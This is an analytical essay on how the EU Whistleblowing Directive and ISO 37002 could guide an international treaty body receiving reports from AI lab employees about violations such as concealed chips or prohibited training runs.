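# The EU Whistleblowing Directive and ISO 37002 as models for an international body receiving reports from AI lab employees

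## The two standards and the body they might serve

Whistleblowing is the reporting of suspected wrongdoing by someone who learned of it through their work. Anyone who sets up a system for it must decide who may report and to whom, how to keep the reporter's name secret, what to do with the report, and how to stop the employer from retaliating. Two documents deal with these problems at length. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the "Whistleblowing Directive", requires every member state to have public authorities that receive reports and laws that protect the people who make them. ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021) gives guidelines for any organisation that wants to run its own reporting system.

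Several recent proposals for international agreements on AI would have employees of AI labs report violations to a recipient outside their own country. In some versions the recipient is a treaty body, an international organisation that checks whether states keep to the agreement. No such body exists for AI. If states founded one, its lawyers would probably start from texts like the EU Whistleblowing Directive and ISO 37002. They would soon face a problem that national authorities seldom have, which is that the home state, meaning the state whose law governs both the lab and its staff, may be the one breaking the treaty.

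### A law for states

An EU directive obliges member states to achieve a result and leaves each of them to pass the national law that achieves it, a step called transposition. The EU adopted the Whistleblowing Directive on 23 October 2019, and the last article addresses it to the member states. A private company in Lyon therefore has to follow the French whistleblowing statute and has no duties under the Directive itself. If a government has failed to pass a statute, an employee generally cannot sue a private employer under the Directive alone.

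Member states had until 17 December 2021 to transpose the Directive. They had two more years to apply the rule requiring companies with 50 to 249 workers to have their own reporting channels. Many were late. According to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026), the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against most member states, several cases went to the EU's Court of Justice, and governments paid significant fines for the delays. By April 2026 all 27 states had passed laws, though none fully complied with the Directive.

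The Directive sets "common minimum standards" (Article 1). Under Article 25, a state may treat reporters better than the Directive requires but may not use transposition to cut protection it already gave. On some matters, including anonymous reports, there is no common rule and each state chooses. The EU therefore has 27 national laws that share a minimum, and the best solutions to copy may be in a particular national law that goes beyond that minimum.

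Six later acts, the latest from June 2024, have amended the Directive, but Articles 1 to 29 still read as they did in 2019. They could change after the Commission's evaluation, which must consider whether the Directive needs amending. The Commission was due to report to the European Parliament and the Council by 17 December 2025, but Whistleblowing Monitor still listed the evaluation as under way four months later.

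### The three routes

A reporting person, or reporter, is someone who passes on information about a breach that they learned through their work. The European Union gives reporters three ways to do this.

An internal channel is a way to report within one's own employer (Articles 7 to 9). Private employers with 50 or more workers must have one. An external channel leads to a competent authority, the national body that a member state designates to receive reports, follow them up and give feedback (Articles 10 to 14). Public disclosure means making the information available to everyone, for example through the press (Article 15).

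States must encourage people to report internally first if the employer can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. Under Article 10, however, reporters can go straight to the authority and have the same protection. Article 15 sets stricter conditions for public disclosure. It protects people who go public after reporting to the authority if no appropriate action followed in time. It also protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that reporting to the authority would bring a risk of retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because it may be colluding with the perpetrator or involved in the breach.

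This passage of the Directive comes closest to the position of a lab employee whose own government is violating a treaty, but its remedy, public disclosure, suits that employee poorly. Going to the press may be the most dangerous route for someone who knows of a secret state AI project, and the employee would depend on the courts of that same state for the protection that follows a lawful public disclosure.

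Most of what a treaty body might borrow is in Articles 10 to 14 and 16 to 18 of the Directive. Articles 10 to 14 govern external channels, including the choice of route (10), the designation of authorities and their duties towards the reporter (11), the design of the channels and the staff who run them (12), the information that authorities must publish (13) and a review of procedures at least every three years (14). Articles 16 to 18 cover confidentiality, personal data and record keeping for both internal and external reporting. The rules against retaliation, in Articles 19 to 24, work through national courts and employment law.

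The Directive covers only one kind of recipient above the national level. Under Article 6(4), a person who reports a covered breach to an institution, body, office or agency of the European Union gets the same protection as someone who uses an external channel. The Directive defines a competent authority as a national authority, so a treaty body with members outside Europe would be neither a competent authority nor an EU agency. An engineer at a Paris lab who reported only to a treaty body would therefore fall outside the Directive, though France could extend its own law to protect such reports.

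### A guideline for organisations

ISO 37002 is a voluntary standard prepared by the committee on the governance of organisations at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. According to *International whistleblowing management system published* (2021), a press release from BSI, the British standards body that led the work, organisations of all sizes can use it to set up and maintain a robust whistleblowing process. ISO confirmed the 2021 edition on 30 July 2026, so it is still current.

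The ISO 37002 guidelines rest on three principles, trust, impartiality and protection, which are meant to apply at every stage from receiving a report to closing the case. ISO connects trust mainly with leaders showing that they want to prevent and address wrongdoing, encouraging people to come forward early, and reducing harm to those who do. The principle of impartiality is reflected in ISO's definition of an investigation as a systematic, independent and documented process that establishes facts and evaluates them objectively. Protection covers the reporter as well as relatives, associates and people who gave support. The table of contents also lists a clause on protecting the subject of a report, whom the Directive calls the person concerned.

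Anyone can read the introduction, scope, first definitions and list of contents of ISO 37002 for free. The full 33-page text costs A$381.99 in the Australian standards shop. This matters a little for a treaty body, because few lab employees will buy a standard to find out how an unfamiliar organisation would treat them. A treaty body that followed ISO 37002 to the letter would therefore still have to write and publish its own procedures.

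A larger difficulty is that ISO 37002 is meant for an organisation dealing with its own wrongdoing. Its introduction describes reports from people within or close to an organisation, which help that organisation find and address wrongdoing early. The same management receives the report, looks into it and puts things right. ISO's definition of an organisation is wide enough to include authorities and institutions, so a treaty body could adopt the guidelines as soon as it opened, but the resulting system would handle complaints about the treaty body itself. It should have such a system, because its inspectors would handle labs' secrets. However, the reports it exists to receive concern labs and governments that it does not manage. It could copy ISO's process for receiving and assessing reports, but to address the wrongdoing it would need other powers, such as a treaty right to inspect sites.

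### The proposals for a treaty body

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence until they can be sure it is safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, with a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate verification. Article X would require that body to maintain reporting channels and member states to protect the people who use them. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

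In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for ways to check compliance with whatever rules states might agree on for AI development that uses thousands of chips. They identify six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware in or around the chips, and the other three rely on people. One of these three is a whistleblower programme, whose reports would go to what they call the Verifier, which could be a rival state or a third party. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study, Harack, Trager and colleagues also count access to personnel among the components of verification and ask whether an international institution should oversee it. They start from the premise that states may be unable to reach otherwise attractive agreements if they cannot check on one another.

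Insiders matter because large AI projects need many people, and large groups find it hard to keep secrets. Developers listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. Any of them might notice that a declaration to the treaty body was false.

Researchers disagree about how well this would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective and point to strong precedent. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness is unclear because a government could confine a violation to a small group of loyal, closely watched staff, and because fewer people would know about it if AI did more of the engineering. The more cautious view looks better founded. Baker and colleagues give figures for one precedent, the American securities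 regulator, whose whistleblower programme contributed to roughly $2 billion or more in fines in 2023. But that regulator is a national agency that takes reports about private firms and has its own government behind it, and a treaty body would have neither advantage when the violator was a state.

Nuclear arms control does not fill the gap either. Scher and colleagues note that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the inspection system built on it would protect an informant from retaliation by a government, unless that government's own law did so. The EU directive is employment law, but it is of interest here because it at least has detailed rules for handling a report from start to finish.

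### Who has to act

Whether a provision of the Directive would work for a treaty body depends largely on who has to do something for it to work.

Some duties require action only from the body that receives reports. The Directive, for instance, requires competent authorities to train the staff who handle reports. A treaty body could put the same duty into its own rules and meet it without needing anything from governments.

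Often, though, the duty falls on employers or courts, and only a state can command those. For example, an international organisation cannot enforce a ban on dismissing or demoting a reporter, because it cannot reinstate an engineer at a lab in California or Beijing. The states that are parties to the treaty must pass the ban into law. The treaty can oblige them to do so, as the European Union obliged its members, but the engineer is not protected until the home state has acted. Even in the European Union, which has a court that can fine member states, the Commission had to open proceedings against most of them over this obligation.

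Finally, a provision may depend on a condition that is absent. The Directive assumes that an authority above the state can make it comply and that the state is usually not the party the reporter accuses, and both conditions are easy to overlook in Europe. The first mattered in Slovakia, where the government set out to abolish the national whistleblowing authority but, according to Whistleblowing Monitor, reversed course after EU enforcement and a court suspension. No existing AI organisation could apply such pressure to its most powerful members.

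It can be hard to tell whether a provision lacks only legislation or also lacks a condition it needs to work. One way to check is to suppose that the home state has passed a perfect statute. If the provision would then work, only legislation was missing. If it would still fail because the police and courts that apply the statute answer to the government the reporter has accused, it lacks a condition that better drafting cannot supply.

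A provision's usefulness can also depend on who breaks the treaty. If a lab hides a training run from a home state that wants to honour the treaty, a national ban on retaliation would be quite useful to the lab's employees, since the government has good reason to enforce it. If the government ordered the training run, the same ban may not protect them at all. Each provision therefore needs to be assessed both for violations by a company acting on its own and for violations by a state.

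### An easy case: what the authority must publish

Article 13 of the Directive is a modest provision and a good place to start. It requires competent authorities to publish at least eight items of information for people thinking of reporting, in a separate section of their websites that is easy to find and use. The table lists each item alongside what a treaty body could put in its place.

| What a competent authority publishes | What a treaty body could publish | What this depends on |
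|---|---|---|
| Conditions for protection | The conditions in each home state's law | Legislation |
| Postal and electronic addresses, phone numbers, and whether it records calls | The same | Its own rules |
| Procedures, including requests for more information and the time limit and content of feedback | The same | Its own rules |
| Confidentiality rules, including EU data protection law | Confidentiality and data rules that it writes itself | Its own rules |
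| The kind of follow-up that a report will get | The same, within the powers that the treaty gives it | Its own rules |
| Remedies against retaliation, and where to get confidential advice | Remedies in each home state; advice that it pays for itself | Legislation for the remedies, its own rules for the advice |
| When a reporter escapes liability for breaking a duty of secrecy | The position in each home state's law | Legislation |
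| Contact details of a national information centre, if there is one | Any such centre in the home state | Legislation |

A treaty body could easily take on the duty to publish. It needs nobody's permission to put up a web page, and four of the eight items it would have to publish describe only its own conduct. The duty would also fill a small gap in the most detailed proposal, by Scher and colleagues. The whistleblower provisions in its Article X require the technical body to maintain channels, but not to tell anyone how to reach them or what will happen to a report.

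The other items call for more care. A French authority can describe the remedies against retaliation knowing that French courts will apply them, but a treaty body that published a similar text for every country would be promising protections that some governments may never have enacted. An employee who relied on that text could lose a career or go to prison. An accurate version would go country by country and state clearly where the home state gives no protection to people who report to the treaty body. Governments might well dislike this, but the body could still publish it as long as the treaty did not give the parties a veto over its publications.

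Publishing the information online also works only if readers can view the page safely. A worker in Denmark can safely visit a Danish authority's website, but a lab employee may not be safe visiting the treaty body's site if their home state is the violator and watches the lab's staff. Baker and colleagues observe that the usual tools for private communication on the internet do not help people who may be under video surveillance or whose computers have been tampered with. The treaty body would have to get the information to these employees another way.

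Article 9 of the Directive requires employers to include in their internal procedures clear and easily accessible information on how to report externally to the competent authorities and, where relevant, to EU bodies. This probably reaches people better than a notice on a treaty body's own website would, since staff see their employer's intranet more often. A treaty body could ask labs to display its address, and some might agree, but every state that hosts a lab would have to legislate to make all of them do it. A government that was hiding a violation would have little reason to require the notice. ISO 37002 is of limited help because the awareness measures in its list of contents are for an organisation's own personnel, and the people the treaty body has to reach work for someone else.

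Article 14, which requires competent authorities to review their procedures at least every three years, is almost as easy to adopt as Article 13. The treaty body could adopt it through its own rules, with one adjustment. Competent authorities must draw on one another's experience as well as their own, and Europe has dozens of them. A single treaty body for AI would have no peer in its field, so it would have to learn from national authorities that handle similar reports, or from treaty organisations that deal with other technologies.

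## Who may report, and about what

A treaty body could accept reports from anyone without any government's consent, but protecting the people who send them is harder. The Directive's rules on scope determine who can claim protection, and for reports on which subjects. A lab employee considering a report to a foreign organisation needs to know both beforehand. In Europe, the rules on subject matter have caused more confusion than the rules on who is covered.

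### The people

Article 4 of the Directive protects people in the private or public sector who learned of a breach in a work-related context. These include employees and civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. The article also protects former staff, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. The measures against retaliation also cover facilitators (people who help the reporter in a work-related context), colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report, and companies that the reporter owns or works for.

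The words "at least" come before the main list, so states should treat its entries as examples. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), which reviews the national laws, a few states instead made the list closed, and several left out groups such as trainees, volunteers, contractors or suppliers.

The Directive requires a link to work because, according to its preamble, reporters need protection when they depend economically on the people they accuse, and ordinary bystanders do not (recital 36). That reasoning is sound when the only danger is dismissal, but it fails when the home state is the violator. A government can take away the passport of a neighbour who photographs lorries unloading at night as easily as that of an employee. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by covering employees, contractors, public officials,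 suppliers, researchers and "other persons with material information", along with family members and close associates who help or are at risk.

Allowing a broad range of workers to report could also help expose secret projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the most relevant hardware companies have about a million employees. Baker and colleagues warn that a government could staff a secret project with a small, loyal research team. The project would still need chips, power and cooling from firms whose employees the government had not chosen.

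### The subjects

Article 2 limits the Directive to breaches of EU law in ten fields, including public procurement, product safety, nuclear safety and the protection of personal data, and to breaches that affect the EU's financial interests or internal market. An annex names the individual laws covered in the ten fields. AI is not one of these fields, although the EU's AI Office has since opened its own reporting tool. The Directive leaves national security and classified information largely to the member states.

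Within those fields, Article 5 defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful, or that is formally lawful but defeats the object or purpose of a rule, such as an arrangement that a company sets up only to avoid tax. A report can concern a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen, or an attempt to conceal one. A reasonable suspicion is enough, though recital 43 excludes unsubstantiated rumours and anything already fully public.

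In April 2026 NEIWA (2026), the network of national whistleblowing authorities, told the Commission that individuals often cannot tell whether their concern falls within the Directive's list of fields, and that this doubt discourages some from reporting and delays others. Many governments have extended their laws to further subjects, each in its own way, which helps people at home but complicates cross-border cases. One NEIWA member remarked that most of the irregularities reported to it concern national law outside the Directive. The list does not explicitly include corruption, and some organisations have ignored reports of it for that reason.

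NEIWA wants a broader minimum that would cover serious wrongdoing in general, including breaches of national law, but exclude personal grievances. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, visited five countries for its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, which reaches a similar view of the legal uncertainty. Nobody can count the people who kept quiet because of this uncertainty, so the size of the effect is a guess, but the authorities that take the calls are well placed to notice it.

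The European Commission found that several national parliaments had dropped "reasonable suspicions", likely future breaches or attempts at concealment from the Directive's definition of "information on breaches". A treaty that relied on national laws would run the same risk in every country that joined, so it should perhaps require parties to copy the definition word for word.

### What a treaty should list

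A treaty on AI would have one subject instead of the Directive's ten, which is a great advantage. Scher and colleagues' draft would protect people who report actual, attempted or planned violations, such as concealed chips, undeclared data centres, prohibited training or research, evasion of verification, and false declarations. An engineer will recognise these more easily than the Directive's "breaches relating to the internal market". But most of the examples combine a fact that an insider can see with one that the insider probably cannot.

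| Violation | What an insider might see | What the insider may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed chips | Crates of AI chips in a building that is not a data centre | Whether the state has declared them |
| Undeclared data centre | Power lines and cooling for thousands of chips | Whether the treaty body already knows of the site |
| Prohibited training | How many chips are running, and for how long | Whether the treaty body granted an exception |
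| False declaration | Internal figures that differ from a draft declaration | Which figures the state finally submitted |

The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary calculations that a chip performs), and an insider can at least estimate whether a run has passed that limit. Nvidia's H100, the draft's reference chip, performs 989 trillion of these operations per second, so a thousand H100s at full speed would pass the limit in just under twelve days. Real runs are slower, but someone who knows the number of chips and the start date can tell roughly how much computation a run has used.

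The limit can change, however. The technical body may authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology. Its Director-General may also immediately change the thresholds for thirty days if waiting would create a security risk. An engineer could therefore easily report a run that the body had approved, or fail to report one that had become illegal the week before.

A treaty should therefore describe violations in terms of what people can observe, and should not require them to know more than that to be protected. The treaty body holds the declarations, so it can compare reports against them. It could also answer hypothetical questions from people who are unsure. This would remove some of the doubt that NEIWA describes, and would not require any change in national law.

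### Honest mistakes and planted lies

Article 6(1) of the Directive protects reporters who had reasonable grounds to believe, when they reported, that the information was true and within the Directive's scope. They must also have reported internally or externally, or made a lawful public disclosure. An engineer who wrongly reports a data centre as undeclared keeps her protection if she had reasonable grounds for her belief. Her motives are irrelevant (recital 32). ISO 37002 uses nearly the same test, under which a belief is reasonable if it rests on what the person has observed, experienced or been told, and someone else in the same position would share it.

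Scher and colleagues ask more of reporters, since their draft covers people who provide "credible information" and do so "in good faith". The good-faith test could lead a court to examine why somebody reported. The European Commission treated it as an error when states added such a test to the rule that frees reporters from liability for breaking a duty of secrecy. The draft also promises incentives and asylum, so a hostile court could find a selfish motive in almost any case. The Directive largely avoids that problem because recital 30 excludes registered informants who report to enforcement authorities for a reward. The credibility test could also cause trouble, because people must decide whether to report before the recipient judges whether their information is credible.

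Some national authorities would like a stricter test too. The NEIWA submission includes a proposal to protect only people whose reports are sufficiently substantiated, since some reports contain very little. It also includes a request that the Commission state clearly that Article 6 sets the only conditions for protection. The second approach suits a treaty body better, because such a body can set aside a thin report without leaving the person who sent it unprotected.

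Article 23(2) requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information and to provide for compensation to anyone harmed by the false report. The penalties should be proportionate so that they do not deter honest reporters (recital 102).

A rival state might want the treaty body to suspect a lab that has done nothing wrong, whether to embarrass the host government, get inspectors into the building, or waste inspections. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of a suspected site, triggered by an allegation) a year in any one party's territory, so each one used on an innocent lab leaves fewer for a guilty one.

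If the rival has recruited someone inside the lab, that person knows the report is false. Article 6 then gives no protection, and Article 23(2) obliges the home state to impose a penalty. These rules deter an agent whom the authorities can identify and arrest, but they have little effect on one who reported anonymously or has already left the country, and none on the government that sent the agent.

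A cleverer rival state would trick an honest employee into making a false report. Its intelligence service might forge a purchase order for 5,000 chips and leave it where an engineer will find it. If she has reasonable grounds to believe the document and reports the purchase, Article 6 of the Directive protects her, as it should. Article 23(2), which penalises knowingly reporting false information, does not apply to her. The two articles separate honest reporters from dishonest ones, so they do not screen out false reports from honest people.

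The treaty body would have to catch that lie by checking the information before it sent inspectors. It could compare the order with its own records of chips, ask the supplier, and look at satellite images of the site. The draft lets the Executive Council request more information before it proposes an inspection. The council, whose first members would be the United States and China, must also approve the inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself whether the report was true or planted. *Article X*, an online version of the same draft, requires only a majority of the council, which on a larger council would make both true and planted reports more likely to lead to an inspection.

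A rival could also send hundreds of reports to bury the real ones. Article 11 of the Directive permits states to let their authorities close repetitive reports that contain nothing new, and deal with serious breaches first when many reports arrive. The Directive has no matching rule on repetition for internal channels, though one NEIWA remark describes people deliberately overwhelming the staff who run them. A treaty body could adopt both Article 11 rules in its own procedures without needing anyone's approval. The rules would give only limited protection, because a state has the resources to make every false report different.

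The penalty for false reports endangers honest reporters when their home state is violating the treaty, because under the Directive the state's own legal system decides whether a reporter lied. A government could move its chips out before inspectors arrived, then cite the empty hall as evidence and prosecute the employee who had reported it. The treaty could forbid such prosecutions until the treaty body had found that the reporter knew the information was false. It could also state that an inspection that finds nothing does not prove the reporter knew this. A violating state might ignore the rule, but doing so would be a second, visible breach of the treaty.

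### Whether to tell the employer first

Articles 7 and 10 of the Directive encourage people to report internally first but leave the choice to them. The European Commission found that several states implemented this incorrectly, with laws that require people to report internally first or allow a direct external report only in specific circumstances.

There are good reasons for employees to report inside the lab first. The European Union cites studies in which most whistleblowers report within their own organisation, and an internal report quickly reaches the people who can fix the problem. It would clear up many misunderstandings, since a worried engineer might learn within an afternoon that the treaty body had approved the training run. It would keep trade secrets inside the company and spare the treaty body a lot of work. It might also lead to an official notification, because the draft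 by Scher and colleagues requires a state that discovers a prohibited run to halt and report it.

Internal reporting assumes an employer that is innocent or willing to be corrected. If the managers ordered the violation, an internal report warns them, gives them time to hide the evidence, and helps them guess who the reporter was when inspectors arrive. Recital 62 of the Directive mentions cases where the person ultimately responsible is involved in the breach or where evidence could disappear. The Directive also gives employers up to three months after acknowledging a report to tell the reporter what they are doing about it, and a thousand chips could finish a prohibited training run several times in that period. NEIWA has concluded, from experience with much less urgent matters, that too much emphasis on internal channels can deter people from reporting or delay the exposure of serious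 wrongdoing.

A treaty could ask people to report to their national authority before the treaty body. That would be reasonable if a company was hiding something from its own government, since the national authority is closer and can send in the police. But if the government was running the project, the rule would send the report to the people it accuses. The reporter may not know which is the case, and this alone is a good reason to let them choose where to report first.

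The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues protects people who give information to the coalition "or a Party", so an engineer at an American lab could apparently report directly to the Chinese government and claim protection from the United States. It is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to that, and insisting on it could mean losing the whole article. Protecting only reports to the treaty body would achieve most of the article's purpose.

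The European rule, which encourages people to report internally first but lets them choose, would therefore work well for an international body with one change. NEIWA's members have noticed that many people begin by telling their manager, and the wording of Article 6 may leave them unprotected until they use a formal channel. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends protecting reports to anyone with authority over the employee. A treaty could adopt that rule, though the home state would have to enforce it.

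### An electrician, a supplier's engineer and a researcher

An electrician whose firm wires data centres might notice that a hall marked as storage on the drawings has the power supply and cooling for racks of servers. The Directive covers her because she works under a contractor, and Article 5 allows the information to be about another organisation she deals with through her work. In a country whose law leaves out contractors, she might have no protection.

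She also does not know what the servers are for. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the rules on monitored clusters apply to any group of linked chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and three eight-chip servers in one building are enough. Nobody could tell such a cluster from an ordinary server room by looking at the cables. The false label on the drawings still gives her reasonable grounds for suspicion, which is all the Directive requires. It is less certain whether her report would count as "credible information" under the draft treaty.

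An engineer at a firm that sells networking equipment might notice that a lab has ordered enough to connect twice as many chips as it admits to having. The Directive includes suppliers among its examples of people close to the evidence (recital 39). The lab would most likely retaliate by cancelling the contract, which would hurt the engineer's company more than the engineer. Article 4 of the Directive protects the company as well. The draft treaty refers to "individuals", their families and their close associates, so it probably does not protect the company. Ganz and Koch advise legislators to write "persons" instead, a term that normally includes companies in American statutes.

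This engineer may also live in a different country from the lab. This helps when the lab's home state is the violator, because its police cannot simply arrest him, but his protection then depends on the law where he lives. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and Scher and colleagues expect it to follow the treaty through special arrangements rather than as a party. Unless those arrangements included the whistleblower article, engineers at the most important suppliers would have no protection under the treaty.

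The researcher is the hardest case. Suppose that a lab trains a model with less than 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft treaty requires no oversight, and tests show that the model gives effective help with making a biological weapon. The lab has broken no rule. The Directive also covers acts that defeat the purpose of a rule, which would include splitting one large run into many small ones to stay under the limit, but this lab has not done that, so the Directive does not protect the researcher. ISO 37002 would count the experiment as wrongdoing, since its definition includes any act that can cause harm, but it is a voluntary guideline. The draft treaty also covers some activities that break no rule, but only those that "pose a serious risk of human extinction", and few researchers could defend such a claim about a single experiment.

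While California was still debating its frontier AI bill, SB 53, the legal think tank LawAI argued in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* for protecting people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. Illinois already has a similar standard for employees in general. Ganz and Koch agree with LawAI and criticise SB 53, as enacted, for covering only certain pathways to catastrophe.

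The main objection to protecting every disclosure about frontier models is that it would expose secrets. LawAI points out that such a law would let a company obtain a competitor's methods by hiring one of its employees. The worry is greater between rival states. LawAI proposes protecting only reports made to a designated office that can keep them secure. A treaty body could be that office if governments trusted it, but that trust would be hard to win.

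The treaty should protect reports about lawful conduct, even though the treaty body cannot punish it. The technical body in the draft sets the limits, and its Director-General can lower them overnight. The body can only do that sensibly if it hears about small experiments with alarming results, and the people who ran them are usually the first to know. The protection should use a standard like LawAI's and apply to reports made to the treaty body but not to the press. The treaty should also say that this protection covers people whose job is to look for dangers. Ganz and Koch warn that employers may otherwise argue that a safety researcher who raised the alarm was merely doing their job, and so was never a whistleblower.

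## Independent channels and designated staff

A lab employee will want to know who opens her report, and whom that person works for, before she sends it. Article 11(2) of the Directive requires competent authorities to set up "independent and autonomous" channels, but Article 12 defines this too narrowly to rule out interference by everyone with a stake in the matter. A treaty body could meet most of the definition even if the accused state influenced its budget, the choice of its director and the decision to send inspectors.

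### What Article 12 means by independence

Under Article 12(1), a channel counts as independent and autonomous if it meets two criteria. The authority must design and run it to keep information complete, intact and confidential, and to prevent unauthorised staff from accessing that information. The channel must also allow durable storage so that investigators can use the information later.

A regulator with 400 employees could comply with Article 12 by opening a separate mailbox, giving only five of them access, and keeping the files on a protected server. But the regulator chooses the five, and Article 12 does not stop it from including its own head.

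These rules separate the channel from the rest of the authority. They don't specify who appoints or can dismiss the head of the authority, who sets its budget, or whether a minister may give instructions on a case. A ministry can fill this role. According to the *NEIWA Whistleblowing Training Guide* (Chovancová, 2025), a survey of the national authorities, the Czech Republic's only competent authority is the Ministry of Justice, so a Czech official who wanted to report that ministry to an outside authority in the country would have to report to the ministry itself.

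The definition is probably this modest because a rule on political independence would have forced some governments to create new bodies. The authorities in the survey include ministries as well as ombudsmen, public prosecutors and anti-corruption agencies. The definition is also adequate for most reports. A food inspectorate has little reason to protect a bakery, so the main danger is that a curious or careless colleague of the designated staff leaks the name of the baker who reported it.

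The definition does not help when the government is the threat. The Slovak government tried to abolish the office that published Chovancová's guide, and the office could have disappeared even if its channel had been completely secure. The Directive allows public disclosure by a reporter who has reason to think that an authority is colluding with the perpetrator, but this has the drawbacks already described for someone who knows of a secret state project.

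### Who handles a report

The European Union requires each authority to designate staff who explain the reporting procedures to anyone who asks, receive reports and follow them up, and stay in contact with the reporter to give feedback and ask for more information (Article 12(4)). Article 12(5) requires these staff to have specific training but does not fix its content or length.

Reports do not always reach the designated staff first. An employee may write to the only official she knows by name, or stop an inspector in a corridor. Under Article 12(3), whoever receives such a report must not disclose anything that might identify the reporter or the person concerned, and must promptly forward the report to the designated staff without changing it. The ban on changes is sensible because a well-meaning official might tidy the text and cut a seemingly minor detail, such as a rack number, that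 an investigator could check. The Directive has no matching rule for internal channels, and NEIWA asks for one in a remark in its submission.

A treaty body could copy all three paragraphs into its staff rules without asking any government. A clerk who received a report in Mandarin would forward the original along with any translation. But the foreign officials a lab employee is most likely to meet may not be the treaty body's staff. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, larger training runs need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The two countries also provide auditors who work inside high-risk organisations, and they interview researchers, though the researcher's home state may oversee the interviews.

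Suppose an engineer at a Chinese lab slips a note to an American inspector. A rule like Article 12(3) would require the inspector to keep the engineer's name from everyone, including the US government, and to pass the note unaltered to the treaty body. The government would probably want to read it first. The treaty could extend the duty to national inspectors, but each government would have to enforce it against its own interest in gathering intelligence. The web version of the draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids part of this problem because officials of a new international agency carry out the interviews and audits, so the agency could impose the duty on them itself.

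The three tasks in Article 12(4) may also need different people. In a national authority, it is convenient for the official who knows the reporter to work on the case too. In a treaty body, follow-up can mean planning an inspection with government representatives, and it is safer if the staff who attend those meetings don't know the reporter's name. One group of handlers could stay in contact with reporters and relay questions and answers, while a separate group checked the facts.

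### Impartial handlers

Article 9(1)(c) of the Directive requires employers to designate an impartial person or department to follow up on internal reports. Articles 11 and 12 contain no such requirement for the staff of competent authorities, perhaps because national law already expects officials to be impartial.

Even for employers, the meaning of "independent" is unsettled. The NEIWA submission proposes that people who handle reports should have no close personal ties to the organisation's management, and that nobody should handle a report if they have a connection with the reported breach or the people involved in it. Commenting on a passage of the preamble about independence and conflicts of interest, the submission also asks how a handler can be independent while reporting directly to the head of the organisation.

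ISO 37002 makes impartiality one of its three principles. It places the "whistleblowing management function", the person or team that runs the system, under the heading of leadership, after the roles of top management and the governing body. A separate clause covers delegated decision-making. Safecall's *ISO 37002 Whistleblowing Standards*, a commercial provider's guide to the standard, interprets impartiality as requiring handlers who have no conflicts of interest and decisions based on facts rather than internal politics. Safecall says this is hardest when a concern implicates senior management, and recommends either an outside provider or a properly structured internal unit. Safecall sells outside services, so it has an interest in that advice, but the same difficulty troubles the NEIWA members.

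*ISO 37002 whistleblowing standard*, published by the software vendor EQS, is an interview with Wim Vandekerckhove, who led the ISO working group. He explains that the Directive obliges organisations to have a policy and confidential channels, while ISO 37002 offers guidance on how to operate them well. Organisations cannot be certified as complying with ISO 37002, but Vandekerckhove notes that a regulator could make parts of it mandatory. A treaty body could likewise write the guidance on impartiality into its own binding regulations, though it could not show lab employees an auditor's certificate that it followed that guidance.

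ISO 37002's focus on an organisation's own wrongdoing is less of a drawback when the accused state has a seat on the treaty body's council. The staff handling the report are then in a similar position to a company's compliance team that has received a report about a board member. In that situation, ISO 37002's separation of the governing body from the people who run the system is more useful than anything in Article 12 of the Directive.

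### Money and training in practice

Article 11(1) requires member states to give competent authorities "adequate resources" but sets no minimum and no way to measure adequacy. Chovancová's survey, which 26 of NEIWA's 32 members answered, gives a rough idea of what governments have provided. She counted part-time staff as half a post.

| Authorities | Average staff for whistleblowing | Median staff for whistleblowing |
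|---|---|---|
| Those that educate potential reporters | 10.4 | 6 |
| Those that do not | 2.8 | 3 |

These are small teams for bodies that may have to deal with every field the Directive covers. Chovancová warns that the results mainly reflect the most active members of the network, so the typical team may be smaller still. Fifteen authorities run training sessions, webinars or online courses. Seven of them work with other organisations to make up for a lack of resources, and five of those seven were short of trainers. Chovancová is writing about how authorities educate potential reporters, so the training figures are weak evidence of how well they prepare their own handlers.

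The better evidence on that point is in NEIWA's submission, which includes a complaint that knowledge varies among staff at external reporting offices and a request for standardised training. Latvia has found a cheap solution. Because trainers were scarce, its State Chancellery and its school of public administration built a four-module online course, mainly for the people whom organisations designate to handle reports. One module gives practice in handling reports, including choosing the right follow-up, protecting the reporter's identity, respecting the rights of the people named and storing the information. A treaty body could start from such a course, but it would have to add instruction on AI chips and training runs, on classified material, and on recognising reports that a rival state has planted.

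The submission also calls for institutional independence, with an "independent authorised officer" who would guarantee the reporter's security, and recommends that states designate supervisory authorities with powers to investigate and enforce. The authorities would gain staff and influence from these changes, so one can discount their support a little, but anyone can confirm the gap they complain of by reading Article 12.

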